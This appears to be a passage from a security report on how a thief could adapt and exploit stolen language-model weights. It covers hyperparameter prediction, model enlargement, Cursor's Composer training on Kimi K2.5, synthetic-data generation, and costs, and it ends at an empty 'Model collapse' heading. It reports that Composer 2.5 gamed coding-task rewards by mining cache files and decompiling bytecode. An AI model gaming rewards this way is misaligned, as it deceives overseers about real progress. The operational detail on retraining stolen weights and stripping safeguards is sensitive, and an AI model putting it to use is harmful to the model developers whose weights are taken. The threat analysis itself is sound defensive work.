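A learning rate that is too low wastes compute, and one that is too high destroys abilities. Trying many settings on a very large model costs too much. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2026), which comes mainly from the Chinese company Meituan, presents a way to predict good settings for a large model from small ones.

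They first trained models with 100 million and 500 million active parameters on the new text, trying nine combinations of learning rate and batch size (the amount of text in each update) for each. The best learning rate fell as the compute budget grew, and the best batch size rose. They also fitted a curve for how the loss on the new text falls with compute C:

L(C) = L₀ + α C^(−γ)

L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and α and γ are fitted constants. The next step is to measure the loss L_init of the existing checkpoint on the new text, before any further training, and run the curve backwards:

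C_pre = [α / (L_init − L₀)]^(1/γ)

C_pre, the checkpoint's equivalent compute, is the compute needed to reach the same loss by training from scratch on the new text. The best settings for further training are those that suit the sum of C_pre and the compute planned for the run. For example, if a stolen model's loss on a collection of code matches that of a model trained from scratch on the collection with 10²¹ FLOP, and the thief plans to use another 3 × 10²¹, the best settings are those for a budget of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

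This suits a thief well, because it requires no information about how the developer trained the model. Zhou and colleagues tested it on two larger checkpoints. One was an ordinary ("dense") 8-billion-parameter model already trained on 6 trillion tokens. The other was a 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, already trained on 5 trillion. They then trained both on another 55 billion tokens, of which 82% were general web text and the rest was split equally between mathematics and code.

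The predicted settings gave the best average benchmark scores of those tested, 51.3 for the dense model and 57.9 for the other. Raising the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the prediction for the dense model and five times for the other, lowered the averages to 47.6 and 50.8. The drop was especially large on reasoning tests such as GSM8K, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign of forgetting. A rate 40% below the prediction lowered the dense model's average by only 0.3 points, so a thief unsure of the right rate would probably do better to guess too low than too high.

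According to Zhou and colleagues, the method reduces the cost of searching for settings by 70% to 90%. It is unclear how well it would work for a frontier model, which may have a hundred times as many parameters as the larger test model. The training text was also mostly general, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the method works when the subject changes sharply, which is when forgetting is worst.

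The equivalent compute is useful for choosing a learning rate, but a thief who used it to value the stolen weights would greatly underestimate them. Zhou and colleagues put it at 7.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the dense model. But the 55-billion-token run alone took 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, and at that rate training on the original 6 trillion tokens took about 2.3 × 10²³, over 300 times the estimate. For the mixture-of-experts model, the ratio is about 50. Some of the gap may come from differences between the old text and the new, and some may come from extending a curve fitted to small models.

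### Enlarging the model

A thief with plenty of chips might steal a model smaller than one they could train themselves. They can enlarge it by copying its weights into a larger model and training the result, a technique called warmstarting. Hobbyists did a crude version of this with a leaked Mistral model, which they stretched to 120 layers by repeating existing layers, with no training afterwards.

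Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, asked when this saves compute over training the larger model from scratch. They widened each layer and left the number of layers alone. Their method sets the weights of each layer in the larger model to

θ_target = λ G(θ_base) + noise

It has three parts:

1. Shrink all the original weights to 40% of their size (λ = 0.4), so that the old part of the network doesn't dominate the new.
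2. Place them in a larger table and fill the rest with zeros (the function G).
3. Add random noise to every entry, with a standard deviation of 1 divided by the square root of the layer's width.

The noise is necessary because new units with identical weights receive identical updates and never learn different things.

Older methods such as Net2Net copy existing units and rescale them so that the enlarged model initially gives the same outputs as the original. Mallik and colleagues' method does not preserve the outputs, so the enlarged model starts out worse, but its loss returned to the original model's level within a few steps and it later beat Net2Net. Like Meituan's prediction method, their method needs only the weights, whereas some other methods also need the optimizer state.

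The experiments used language models with 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 10, 20 or 30 tokens per parameter. At several levels of compute, Mallik and colleagues compared final loss across growth factors, where a factor of 2 means twice as many parameters. A factor of 2 was the most reliable choice. As the factor increased, the benefit of enlarging a trained model rose and then fell, and beyond a certain factor, training from scratch was at least as good. Language models enlarged with Net2Net were no better than models trained from scratch once each had finished its planned training.

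The advantage also depends on how long the larger model trains. Mallik and colleagues fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

separately to enlarged models and to models trained from scratch, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters fitted constants. The difference between the two curves shows where each approach is better. For doubled models, the gain was largest at budgets below 20 tokens per parameter and shrank as training continued, until starting from scratch was better.

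Developers now train far beyond that range. Meituan's 8-billion-parameter checkpoint was trained on 750 tokens per parameter. A thief who enlarged a model and trained it that thoroughly would probably lose the whole advantage. Mallik and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Liew and Kato, which found that the gains shrink when the original model was trained for a very long time, as a stolen frontier model will have been.

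Even a short run would be expensive. Doubling a dense model from 50 billion to 100 billion parameters and training it on 20 tokens per parameter takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 830,000 hours on one H100. These experiments also compare enlarging a model only with training the larger model from scratch. They do not test whether enlarging it beats using the same compute to train it further at its original size, which a thief would also want to know. For a model already near the frontier, further training at the original size looks safer, and it is what Cursor did.

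### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor makes a code editor in which AI agents read files, run commands and change programs. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a model for this work. Cursor's launch announcement did not mention that the model was based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but an outside developer soon found out. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

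#### The starting point

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor compared three open-weight models on their knowledge of programming libraries, their ability to track many edits to a file, and how well they predicted Cursor's private code. Kimi answered 83.2% of the knowledge questions correctly, against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek's model did better than Kimi on the other two tests, but Kimi was strong overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

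The team ignored scores on agent benchmarks because reinforcement learning can change those abilities drastically. If that is right, knowledge matters most in a stolen checkpoint for someone who plans to do a lot of reinforcement learning. However, a thief has to use whatever model they managed to steal.

#### Continued pretraining

Cursor first trained the model on a large mix of text, mostly code. It used most of the compute on passages of about 32,000 tokens, then ran a shorter phase with passages of up to 256,000 tokens and a brief round of fine-tuning on coding tasks. During training, the loss on Cursor's own code fell steadily with the logarithm of the amount of training, so each equal improvement took several times more text than the last.

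To test whether continued pretraining helped the later reinforcement learning, the team ran a smaller experiment on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. It made three versions with small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, fine-tuned each on the same small dataset, and gave each the same reinforcement learning run. Versions with a lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush summarizes this as better base knowledge reliably producing a better agent. Three versions of one model are limited evidence for "reliably", but the result makes it less likely that a thief could skip continued pretraining and get the same benefit from reinforcement learning.

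Cursor also added layers that predict several tokens ahead, which makes the model faster to run. Cursor trained these layers from random weights to match the main model's exact output probabilities. Only someone who has the model's weights can add parts to it like this.

#### Reinforcement learning

The model then attempted a large set of coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools that customers' agents use. It made several attempts at each task, as in GRPO, and the rewards covered correctness, brevity, coding style and communication. Training used each task only once and updated all the weights.

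Cursor dropped a step from GRPO, a training method that scores each attempt in a group by subtracting the group's average reward and then dividing by the standard deviation. Cursor removed the division so that trivial differences would not count as much as success. Suppose two attempts at a task are both correct but one is slightly longer, so they earn 1.00 and 0.99. With the division, their scores become +1 and −1, the same as for one right and one wrong answer.

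For long tasks, the model learned to summarize its own work and continue from the summary. Every token in such a chain received the final reward, so training favored summaries that kept the information needed later. A length penalty rose steeply at first and then flattened as outputs grew longer, which encouraged the model to finish easy tasks quickly without cutting short its work on hard ones.

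Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning can add to a model. Some argue that it mainly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find. If so, training should raise the model's average score but not its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Cursor found that both rose. This supports the view that a thief could teach a stolen model to solve new problems, but Cursor's result covers only coding tasks and a model that had already gained knowledge from continued pretraining.

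#### Scores before and after

The table compares Kimi K2.5 with the two Composer models. CursorBench uses real tasks from Cursor's engineers, SWE-bench Multilingual uses bug reports for software in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench uses command-line tasks. Cursor tested Kimi with its own software, and the second row gives the scores Moonshot published. The Composer 2.5 scores come from Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* (2026).

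| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | – | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2 (version 3.1) | 79.8 | 69.3 |

Composer 2 improved most over Kimi on CursorBench, the test most like its training, where it scored 25 points higher. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored less than a point above Moonshot's published score for Kimi. Part of the gain therefore reflects a closer fit with Cursor's tools. The 11- to 14-point improvement on Terminal-Bench is better evidence of broader ability. Cursor gives no scores for the model after continued pretraining alone, so the contributions of the two training stages are hard to separate.

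When Composer 2 came out, it ranked between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9) on CursorBench. Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model it was built from, had been far behind both. Further training brought that model close to the best closed ones, though only in one field and mainly on the benchmark of the company that trained it.

For Composer 2.5, which followed in May 2026, Cursor went back to the same Kimi checkpoint and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Specific mistakes barely affect the single reward for a long task, so Cursor also added a form of on-policy distillation to correct them. When the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, for example, Cursor inserted a list of the available tools as a hint just before the mistake. The model with the hint then served as the teacher, and Cursor trained the same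 model to match its probabilities without the hint.

The CursorBench scores of the two Composer models come from different versions of the test and may not be comparable. On the public tests, Composer 2.5 scored 6 and 8 points higher than its predecessor. Outside measurements support the claim that Composer 2.5 was competitive. DeepLearning.AI reports in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* that the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it at 63 on an index of coding tasks, against 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. The average task cost $0.44 with Composer 2.5 and $4.14 with Opus. Some users were less impressed, including one quoted by Handy AI who said it "wasn't even close in practice".

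The comparison also went out of date quickly. In Cursor's own table for CursorBench 3.1, Claude Fable 5 scores 72.9%, almost ten points above Composer 2.5, but it costs $18.02 per task, compared with $0.55 for Composer 2.5.

#### How much the base contributed

Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that roughly a quarter of the compute used to train Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Cursor's technical report doesn't include this breakdown or the number of tokens in either stage, so the figure rests on Robinson's statement. For Composer 2.5, Handy AI puts Cursor's share of the compute at 85%.

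If both figures count the base in the same way, Cursor used about 3 times the base model's compute on Composer 2 and 5.7 times on Composer 2.5, which is nearly twice as much. Pretraining a model with Kimi's 32 billion active parameters takes about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP per 10 trillion tokens. Cursor's part of Composer 2 therefore took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for each 10 trillion tokens in Kimi's training. That is about 4 million hours on one H100, which would cost $12 million at $3 an hour.

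By this measure, the free base saved Cursor only a quarter of the compute for Composer 2 and 15% for Composer 2.5. A thief who trained on the same scale would save about as much, which is far less than the ratio of pretraining to fine-tuning costs would suggest. But the base also saved Cursor months and spared it from collecting trillions of tokens of general text, working out a pretraining recipe and paying for failed experiments.

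Cursor used the optimizer AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the continued pretraining of Composer 2, and Muon for that of Composer 2.5. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, so at least one used a different optimizer from Moonshot's and could not simply have resumed from Moonshot's saved optimizer state.

Cursor later tried to stop relying on other developers' weights. When it announced Composer 2.5, it said it was training a much larger model from scratch with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute. SpaceXAI acquired Cursor and in July 2026 released Grok 4.5, which the two had trained together, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that by November Cursor was considering dropping Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. A stolen base model would carry much greater legal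 and political risks, so a thief with enough compute would have an even stronger reason to replace it eventually.

### What a thief would find harder

Cursor had resources that do not come with the weights. It drew training tasks from its customers' work and had software that could run hundreds of thousands of isolated coding environments at once. Fireworks AI ran the model to generate attempts at these tasks, and Cursor trained it on its own chips. A thief would have to build or rent all this without revealing what the model was.

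The training tasks need constant attention. As Composer 2.5 improved, it found ways to get rewards without doing the work. In some tasks, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. The model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring agents. A less careful team could train a stolen model to cheat and mistake the rising rewards for progress.

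#### A finished assistant instead of a base model

Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 its base model but doesn't say whether it started from a checkpoint from before or after Moonshot's post-training. A thief who has only the finished assistant would need to mix conversations and worked reasoning into any continued pretraining, as when converting the model to a new design. Otherwise, the model would lose some of what post-training added.

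Reinforcement learning can start directly from a finished assistant, whose existing skills help it succeed often enough to learn. However, earlier post-training has usually made its answers less varied, so a group of attempts at the same problem is more often all correct or all wrong, which gives no training signal.

#### A compressed copy

A copy compressed to 4 bits per weight can store only 16 values within each group of weights. Suppose the values in one group run from −0.08 to 0.08, spaced about 0.011 apart. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a typical update moves a weight by at most about 0.00005. If the thief stored the updated weight in the same 4-bit format, it would round back to its old value every time.

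The thief therefore has to convert the weights to a more precise format before training all of them, as hobbyists did with Mistral's leaked model. The conversion makes small changes to the weights possible again, but it doesn't recover the information that the compression discarded. Further training can repair some of the loss, but this takes extra compute.

Training can work at low precision. During reinforcement learning, Cursor used 4-bit numbers for much of the forward pass and 8-bit numbers for the corresponding part of the backward pass. But training broke down with the standard way of scaling the 4-bit numbers, and it also broke down after about a hundred updates with a faster but less exact form of division.

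#### Long training and adaptability

A model that has trained for a very long time may be harder to change. Mallik and colleagues connect this with research on "plasticity", a network's ability to keep learning. In networks that have lost plasticity, some units have stopped responding, and the weights have often grown large. Shrinking the weights before enlarging a model is partly a remedy for this.

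The direct evidence here concerns enlarged models, and even for those it shows only that the benefit shrinks. Kimi K2.5 was a large, finished product, yet it improved by 25 points on the test Cursor cared about. Long training therefore probably raises the cost of adapting a stolen model without preventing it.

#### Memory and matching software

Training all the weights of the hypothetical trillion-parameter model takes roughly 200 H100s. Reinforcement learning also needs a second copy of the model to generate attempts at the training tasks, and the thief has to update that copy as training proceeds. Cursor updated its second copy by sending only the changes to the weights, which came to a few gigabytes per update.

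A thief with fewer chips can freeze the stolen weights and train small added tables instead. For a table of 8,000 by 8,000 weights, a common method adds one table of 8,000 by 16 and another of 16 by 8,000, whose product adjusts the original. The two added tables contain 256,000 weights, 0.4% as many as the original's 64 million. If the same ratio held throughout the model, the thief would train 4 billion weights, which take up 64 gigabytes with their optimizer state. These and the frozen 4-bit weights fit on eight H100s, not counting the memory needed to process text. This method is enough for most fine-tuning and some reinforcement learning, but it is less suitable for continued pretraining because so few added weights can absorb only a limited amount of new knowledge.

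In mixture-of-experts models, the software that generates the attempts and the software that trains on them can send the same token to different experts, because they do the arithmetic slightly differently. The training algorithm then adjusts weights that had no part in producing the token. Cursor solved this by recording which experts processed each token and reusing most of those choices in training. A thief whose stolen model has an unfamiliar design would have to build such tools without the developer's help.

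Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that removing safeguards is cheap when the weights are available.

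## Generating synthetic training data with the stolen model

Distilling the stolen model or training it further requires text and tasks. The thief doesn't have the developer's data, but the stolen model can generate a replacement. Because this synthetic data is ordinary text, the thief can use it to train a student model with any architecture or tokenizer, and can keep using it after deleting the stolen model.

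The evidence comes from open-weight models and developers' reports. In most of the controlled experiments, the model that wrote the data (the generator) had at most 70 billion parameters and the student at most 8 billion. Those experiments don't test how much a frontier model's text would help a large student.

### What the model can produce

Suppose a web page contains the sentences "The town's first tram line opened in 1901. The 6 km trip took 24 minutes." The table shows six things a model could make from them.

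| Product | Example |
|---|---|
| Rewritten text | "In 1901 the town opened its first tram line, which covered 6 km in 24 minutes." |
| Question-and-answer pair | "How long was the line?", with the answer "6 km" |
| Worked reasoning | "24 minutes is 0.4 hours, and 6 / 0.4 = 15, so the trams averaged 15 km/h." |
| Record of an agent using tools | An agent looks up the first Sunday tram, gets an error because it wrote the date in the wrong format, corrects the date and reports the time |
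| Task with an automatic check | "Write a program that computes average speed from distance and time." The program passes if it returns 15 for 6 km and 24 minutes |
| Grade | 2 out of 5 for educational value |

Rewritten text and question-and-answer pairs mostly go into pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning and records of agents' work go into fine-tuning and, increasingly, into the last part of pretraining. Tasks that come with checks are used for reinforcement learning.

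A thief could also use the stolen model to grade existing texts and choose which ones to train on. In the FineWeb project, which built a public collection of web pages, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, and the grades were used to train a small classifier. The stolen model would have to grade only a sample of the pages, because a classifier like this could sort the rest with little compute.

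### From seed text to training set

A pipeline for synthetic data starts with seeds, such as web pages, textbook chapters or exam questions. A model given the same prompt a million times keeps repeating topics and phrasings. Seeds vary the output and can supply facts that the model would otherwise have to recall. They help even when the model writes something entirely new. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues generated synthetic textbooks by giving a model keywords drawn at random from web text.

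The prompt tells the model what to do with the seed. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), one of the best prompts tested asks for a mathematical word problem based on the page, with a step-by-step solution. A prompt in *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) asks for a new exam question in the same field as an existing one and of similar difficulty. It tells the model to solve the question before replying, to make sure only one option is correct.

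The model then generates one or more outputs for each prompt, at a temperature high enough to make them differ. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) generated up to 32 rewrites of each web page at a temperature of 1. A hard mathematics problem may need as many attempts, because most fail.

The next step is to check the generated data. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known one, or run code against tests. In *Kimi K2*, Moonshot AI's Kimi Team (2025) checked rewritten text by comparing the meaning of each new passage with that of its source.

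A good check can matter more than a good generator. Suppose the generator solves a share p of the problems, and the check accepts every correct solution but also lets through a share f of the wrong ones. The share of wrong solutions in the training set is then

error share = (1 − p) f / [p + (1 − p) f]

If a generator is right 60% of the time and a check passes 2% of its wrong answers, 1.3% of the resulting dataset is wrong. That is a lower error rate than the 5.3% from a generator that is right 90% of the time with a check that passes half of its wrong answers.

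The pipeline then removes duplicates, including near-copies, which it can find by comparing short runs of words. It should also remove anything that overlaps with benchmark questions, or the thief will overestimate the student model. Rewriting doesn't seem to increase this overlap. Niklaus and colleagues found 735 suspect documents per billion tokens in their rewritten text and 841 in the original web pages.

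Finally, the thief mixes the synthetic text with human text. The best share of synthetic text depends on the kind of text and on the experiment. Kang and colleagues got the best results with about 30% rewritten text, but for textbooks generated from scratch the best share was often below 5% in small runs. Niklaus and colleagues found improvements at every share from 10% to 90%, with the largest between 60% and 80%.

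In their experiments, the choice of generator also affected the results less than the choice of seeds or prompt. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. With the human text in the mix held constant, changing the source of the seeds moved the average by up to 1.8 points, and changing the prompt moved it by up to 3.5. The averages for generators with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters differed by only 0.6. Stealing the weights gives a thief the generator, but the thief still has to find the seeds and develop the prompts.

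### Gains in pretraining

The simplest use of synthetic data is to get more out of a limited supply of good text. Training repeatedly on the same pages soon stops helping. The Kimi Team compared repetition with rewriting on an early checkpoint of Kimi K2, using SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. After ten passes over the original text, the model answered 23.8% of the questions correctly. Training ten times on a single rewrite raised this to 27.4%, and training once on each of ten different rewrites raised it to 28.9%. The team rewrote each of its larger collections of text at most twice.

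*BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI Team, 2025) tested a more varied set of rewrites, turning web pages into questions and answers, lessons and other formats. The next table gives two of its experiments and two by other teams. The scores are benchmark averages, except in the last row, which gives the loss on web text (lower is better).

| Experiment | Student and training text | Synthetic share | Web text only | With synthetic text |
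|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI, full method | 8B parameters, 180B tokens | 40% | 56.6 | 63.7 |
| DatologyAI, rewrites of the same pages | 1B parameters, 20B tokens | 50% | 45.5 | 49.2 |
| Niklaus and colleagues, best format | 1.2B parameters, 21B tokens | 50% | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| Kim and colleagues, 32 rewrites per page | 300M parameters, 200M distinct web tokens | tuned for each run | 3.55 | 3.41 |

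In DatologyAI's largest experiment, an 8-billion-parameter student matched one trained on 180 billion tokens of ordinary web text after training on 23 billion tokens, a 7.7-fold speedup. Part of the speedup comes from better source text, because the company rewrote carefully selected pages while the comparison text had little filtering. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

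The second row is a fairer test of rewriting itself because both student models first trained on the same 10 billion tokens of good web text. One then trained on that text again, while the other trained on rewritten versions of it and scored 3.7 points higher. A student trained on 20 billion tokens of different human text scored 46.2, so the rewrites were more useful than new human text.

Kang and colleagues report gains of a similar size. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Their web text was unfiltered, which makes it easy to improve on. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on synthetic textbooks alone was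 clearly worse.

Experiments by Niklaus and colleagues suggest one reason to mix synthetic text with web text. Training on text reformatted as tables raised their student models' scores on a reading comprehension test by 18.7 points but lowered them on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Adding web text reversed much of that drop. Some of the gain in reading comprehension may come from practice with the test's format, since the rewritten pages contain questions and answers.

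The arrangement of the text also matters. Kim and colleagues joined all the rewrites of a page into one long document, with the original at the end. With 32 rewrites per page, this was equivalent to having 1.64 times as much web text, compared with 1.48 times for separate rewrites. Another version, in which the generator inserted explanations between the parts of a page, reached 1.80 times. The advantage over separate rewrites grew with the number of generations per page.

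The effect of model size on these gains is less clear. DatologyAI's data beat ordinary web text by about as much at 8 billion parameters as at 1 billion. But Kang and colleagues found that larger models did better with a smaller share of synthetic text, and that the benefit of synthetic textbooks seemed to shrink as models grew.

Developers nevertheless use synthetic text at very large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. For this family of models, the developers generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rewritten web text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on an unrelated family of open models, reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Neither developer trained a second model of the same size without synthetic text, so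 these reports show that developers trust the method but don't measure how much it helps.

### Worked solutions, agent records and tasks

Synthetic data is even more important in post-training, because the web contains few records of an agent completing a long task. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that the developers of Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and other models rely mainly on synthetic data to train agents, but don't release it. A stolen model that has learned to complete such tasks could generate new examples of them.

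The Kimi Team's method shows what this would involve:

1. Collect descriptions of tools. The team took more than 3,000 real ones from public code repositories and had a model invent over 20,000 others, in fields from financial trading to robot control.
2. Create thousands of agents, each with its own instructions and set of tools, and write tasks for them. Each task comes with a rubric, a list of criteria for success.
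3. Have each agent attempt its tasks. Other models play the users, and a simulator returns the results of each tool call, including occasional failures.
4. Have another model judge each attempt against the rubric, and keep only those that meet it.

For programming, the team added real environments that ran the code and its tests. The pipeline produced tens of thousands of examples for fine-tuning. A thief could use the stolen model for every role in the pipeline, but would still have to build the simulator and the programming environments.

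Ordinary text can also be a source of agent records. A repair manual, for instance, already describes a sequence of checks and actions. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) presents a pipeline that turns text into conversations in which an agent uses tools, without needing a ready-made set of tools. Models trained on these conversations improved significantly on tool-use benchmarks.

Few developers publish a comparison that isolates the benefit of synthetic data in post-training. The Kimi Team reports strong scores for the finished model but none for a version trained without the tool-use examples. Cursor changed several things at once between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, so its results don't show how much the extra synthetic tasks helped.

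Some of the distillation experiments measure the effect of synthetic data more cleanly, because a teacher's written solutions are synthetic data. In the byte-prefix experiments by Wang and colleagues, training on a teacher's text alone raised the student's average score by 2 to 10 points, depending on the teacher. The teacher with the lowest score produced the largest gain, so a thief can't assume that the best model produces the best training data for a small student.

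### Whether a stronger generator helps

Large models are little better than modest-sized ones at rewriting web text into training data. Kang and colleagues compared Llama 3 models with 3 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model produced better text than the smallest model, but the largest model did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one, and did consistently worse when rewriting pages in a clear, encyclopedic style.

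DatologyAI found a similar pattern. Student models trained on text from Llama models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters scored 47.3, 48.8 and 49.2, respectively. Among four generators from different developers, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark scores but produced the most useful text, though the differences in usefulness were only about one point.

Niklaus and colleagues tested whether larger students need larger generators, using students with up to 6.2 billion parameters and generators from the Gemma 3 family. The largest student averaged 16.9 when trained on text from the 1-billion-parameter generator and 16.7 when trained on text from the 27-billion-parameter one. In a comparison of small models, the best generator was SmolLM2, whose own training had included rewriting tasks.

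SmolLM2 followed instructions less reliably than its rivals. In a sample of 1,000 mathematics problems, only 68% of its outputs had complete solutions, while every output from a Qwen3 model of the same size had the required parts. But 115 of Qwen3's outputs began with the same text, while no opening appeared more than three times in SmolLM2's. Niklaus and colleagues call this repetitiveness "template collapse" and think that SmolLM2's variety explains its advantage. Post-training tends to make answers more uniform, so a stolen assistant's outputs might also be repetitive.

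These results apply to tasks in which the source supplies the facts and the generator only rearranges them. Niklaus and colleagues found a partial exception, in which a 4-billion-parameter generator did better than smaller ones on a prompt that required planning before rewriting. DatologyAI also expects larger generators to have advantages in knowledge and reasoning that its experiments did not capture.

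A stronger generator should matter most when it has to solve a problem itself. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a correct solution takes 1/p attempts on average. A model that succeeds half the time needs an average of two attempts, one that succeeds 1% of the time needs 100, and one that never succeeds can't produce a correct solution however many times it tries. The same applies to long agent tasks and to problems that have a correct answer but are hard enough to be useful for training a good student.

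Developers sometimes generate synthetic data with models stronger than their own. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company SK Telecom, describes pretraining on about 8.2 trillion tokens, including new synthetic data from both stronger open-weight models and the company's own models. A thief would therefore do best to use a small open-weight model to rewrite web pages and save the stolen model for solving hard problems, producing agent records, creating new tasks and grading.

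The thief can also train the stolen model to write better data. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains its generator with rewards for quality and for faithfulness to the source. To save memory, the thief might instead train a small generator and use the stolen model to score its output.

### What a trillion tokens cost

If a third of the data in a 3-trillion-token pretraining run is synthetic, the run needs 1 trillion synthetic tokens. Generating them with a stolen model that has 100 billion active parameters takes 2 × 100 billion × 1 trillion, or 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

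The cost depends on how efficiently the chips generate text. If each chip performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, a quarter of the rate assumed earlier for training, the work takes 2 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, or about 560,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $1.1 million.

Published runs have been slower. Niklaus and colleagues list the H100 hours that several teams used to generate synthetic datasets. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model took about 352,000 H100 hours to generate 400 billion tokens. That is roughly 316 tokens, or 4.4 × 10¹³ operations, a second per chip, less than half the assumed rate. Mixtral, which has about 13 billion active parameters, took more than 10,000 H100 hours to generate 25 billion tokens. The middle rows of the table scale these figures to 100 billion active parameters, assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of active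 parameters.

| Basis of the estimate | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed 10¹⁴ operations a second | 560,000 | $1.1 million |
| Scaled from the Llama run | 1.3 million | $2.5 million |
| Scaled from the Mixtral run | at least 3.1 million | at least $6.2 million |
| API at an assumed $25 per million output tokens | – | $25 million |

The first three costs would be 50% higher at $3 an hour, the price used in earlier estimates. On these assumptions, buying the text would cost 4 to 22 times as much as generating the same amount with the stolen model. The Llama estimate, about 10 times as much, is probably the most useful because it comes from a large run on the same kind of chip. At the speed of that run, a thousand chips would take 52 days to generate the text.

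The table covers only writing. To rewrite web pages, the model also has to read them, which takes another 2 × 10²³ FLOP if the pages are as long as the rewritten versions. The model reads faster than it writes, so at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, reading would add only about 140,000 chip-hours. If the checks reject three of every four outputs, a trillion usable tokens take four times as much compute.

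A small model is far cheaper than either option. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, to write 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 H100 hours. At that speed, a trillion tokens take 30,000 hours and cost about $60,000. Rewriting web pages with the stolen model would therefore cost about 40 times as much as using a small model that is free to download, and the results would probably be no better.

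Post-training needs much less text. Collecting 100,000 worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each would require generating 4 billion tokens if one attempt in four passed the checks. That would cost about $10,000 at the speed of the Llama run and $100,000 through the API. A well-funded company could pay either, so the saving matters less here than whether the developer would block the account or hide the model's reasoning.

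### Repeated errors and narrow variety

A single model tends to repeat the same mistakes in the text it generates, whereas human authors make different mistakes that partly cancel out across a large collection. If the stolen model has the wrong year for a treaty, it may repeat that year in thousands of lessons, and the student model will learn it as a well-supported fact. Asking the stolen model the same question several times and keeping the most common answer removes random errors but not consistent ones. The student can also pick up the stolen model's habits and biases.

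Seeds reduce the problem because the model can take the year from the source, but a rewrite can still change or add facts. The Kimi Team lists factual accuracy, invented content and unintended toxicity among the open problems of using synthetic data on a larger scale. The developers of K2-Horizon left most of their synthetic data unverified.

Poor synthetic text can harm a model even if the model later trains on real text. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained first on synthetic text of high, medium or low quality, then on a fixed amount of real text. High-quality text improved the final loss, and larger amounts improved it further. Medium-quality text helped a little in larger amounts. Low-quality text left the model worse than training on the real text alone.

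The effects of low variety appear later in training. DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter students on a trillion tokens, far more than such small models usually get. Students trained on text in a single format improved quickly, then leveled off or got worse compared with students trained on web text. The advantage of students trained on varied rewrites kept growing. A short test run could therefore mislead a thief about how useful a synthetic dataset will be in a longer run.

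### Model collapse

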